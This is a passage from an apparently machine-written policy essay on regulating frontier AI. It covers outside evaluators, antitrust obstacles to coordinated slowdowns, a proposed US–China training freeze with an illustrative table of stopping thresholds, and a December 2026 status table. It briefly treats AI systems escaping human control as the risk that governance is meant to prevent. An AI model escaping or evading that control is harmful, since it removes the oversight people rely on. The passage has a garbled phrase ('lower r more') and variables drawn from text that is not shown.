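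A regulator can also be wrong or have its own motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. This is somewhat unfair, since in June Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and wanted to limit the regulator's power to his four areas of risk. But officials could still misuse that power, especially if the law let them decide what counts as dangerous.

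Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can judge models one at a time, because scientists can't tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". If a regulator's test is no better than Halden's, passing it adds little evidence of safety, but may lead the public and Halden's own staff to stop looking for problems.

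The power to block a model can also make discounting worse, because a legal threshold would put every developer under the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic to find that its models were below the line. Outside evaluators and the power to block are therefore much more useful together, because the company that would suffer from a finding doesn't control it, and the regulator makes sure that someone acts on it. An agency should assign the evaluators, since a company choosing its own will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

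### Antitrust law and smaller companies

The law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because their customers would get less for their money. In September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal deal to slow AI development. The customers argued that the deal would delay improvements to their subscriptions, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report published by KUCB.

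Publicly supporting the same essay isn't necessarily an agreement under antitrust law, but the risk of a lawsuit is still an obstacle. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to begin setting voluntary standards before Congress acted, because legislation is slow. This part of his plan is the most exposed to antitrust law.

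A compulsory waiting period avoids the problem because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. Halden can also pause, admit outside evaluators or publish a safety case without anyone else's consent. Telling its rival about a fault should be easier to defend than agreeing on a launch date, and it might lower r more.

Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would shut them out. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is six months behind the leaders. He told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever had the strongest model when it began. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power and money.

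Critics are right that a freeze on all developers would preserve the leaders' lead over their followers. A rule that slows only frontier models would narrow that lead, because followers could keep working while the leaders waited. Lawmakers can also require less paperwork from smaller developers. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan placed its main duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

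Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. If small companies are exempt from the checks, one of them could catch up and take the lead while more careful companies wait. The exemption should end, and the same checks should apply, when a company's model reaches the dangerous level of capability, whatever the company earns.

### A negotiated freeze with China

American rules can't stop Chinese developers. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, wants the two governments to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models, KUCB reports. The freeze would last until both could ensure that leading AI systems could not escape human control. Rice still thinks America should try to win the AI race if it "can be won safely".

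Her freeze would end when the evidence was good enough rather than on a fixed date, so the burden of proof would lie with those who wanted to continue. The freeze would also remove the main reason for overriding a warning, that the other country would go on. But each government would have to trust that the other had really stopped. Amodei wrote that any agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" unless it is limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival.

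Some rough numbers show why he offered both options. In the earlier example, losing control of AI counts as 100, a Chinese victory as 50 and the ordinary harm from a pause as 2. If an American pause would remove the danger from American systems, and r is zero, the United States should pause alone only when the chance of danger is above 52%.

| Agreement | Expected loss from cheating | Stopping threshold |
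|---|---|---|
| None, and China wins if America pauses | 50 | 52% |
| Full freeze, no inspection, 40% chance that China cheats and wins | 20 | 22% |
| The same freeze, with inspectors who catch 80% of cheating in time | 4 | 6% |
| Limited deal, no inspection, with cheating worth only 5 | 2 | 4% |

At 17%, a freeze is enough only if it is inspected. An inspected freeze is enough even though the inspectors miss a fifth of the cheating, so verification doesn't have to be perfect unless a single undetected violation would itself be a catastrophe. The limited deal appears to do better still, but it would probably prevent less of the danger. If it prevented only half, its threshold would double to 8%.

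Checking another country's compliance would still be hard. An evaluator at OpenAI can examine code, training data and monitoring records, but an inspector who sees only the outside of a foreign data centre can't tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Finding out would require each country to let the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, examine some of its most valuable secrets, and both would worry about spying.

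Neither government has agreed to try, and Amodei's call for a slowdown met hostility in both countries. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed a White House step to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could let one country warn the other about a fault that both countries' AI systems might have, though it wouldn't limit anyone's AI. Officials who used it would also learn whether the other side reports honestly, which they would need to know before making a larger agreement.

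### What was in place by 1 December 2026

| Arrangement | Adopted | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic; a pilot with four groups at OpenAI | Employee-like access at every frontier developer |
| Safety cases | OpenAI's rules for its own research | Common standards at agreed capability thresholds |
| Incident reporting | Laws in three states; steps towards a US–China hotline | A federal duty to report |
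| Board oversight | A voluntary promise by six companies | Putting the promise into law |
| Waiting period | Anthropic's own 14-day rule | 60 to 90 days for all developers |
| Government power to block | No general federal power | Amodei's plan; the Frontier Act |
| Coordinated pause | None | Rice's freeze with China |

The federal government had asked for early access to new models but did not require it. aicentral's *Free to Build* describes a June executive order under which companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, until Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Amodei, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

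The November elections made legislation more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably possible. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override.

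Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protections could win majorities large enough to override a presidential veto. Those measures would help a warning reach people outside the company. A compulsory wait, or a power to stop training, would be much harder to pass over a veto. Wiblin also suggests requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. Any company that couldn't meet the standard would have to pause, and politicians who want to beat China would have their own reason to vote for the requirement.
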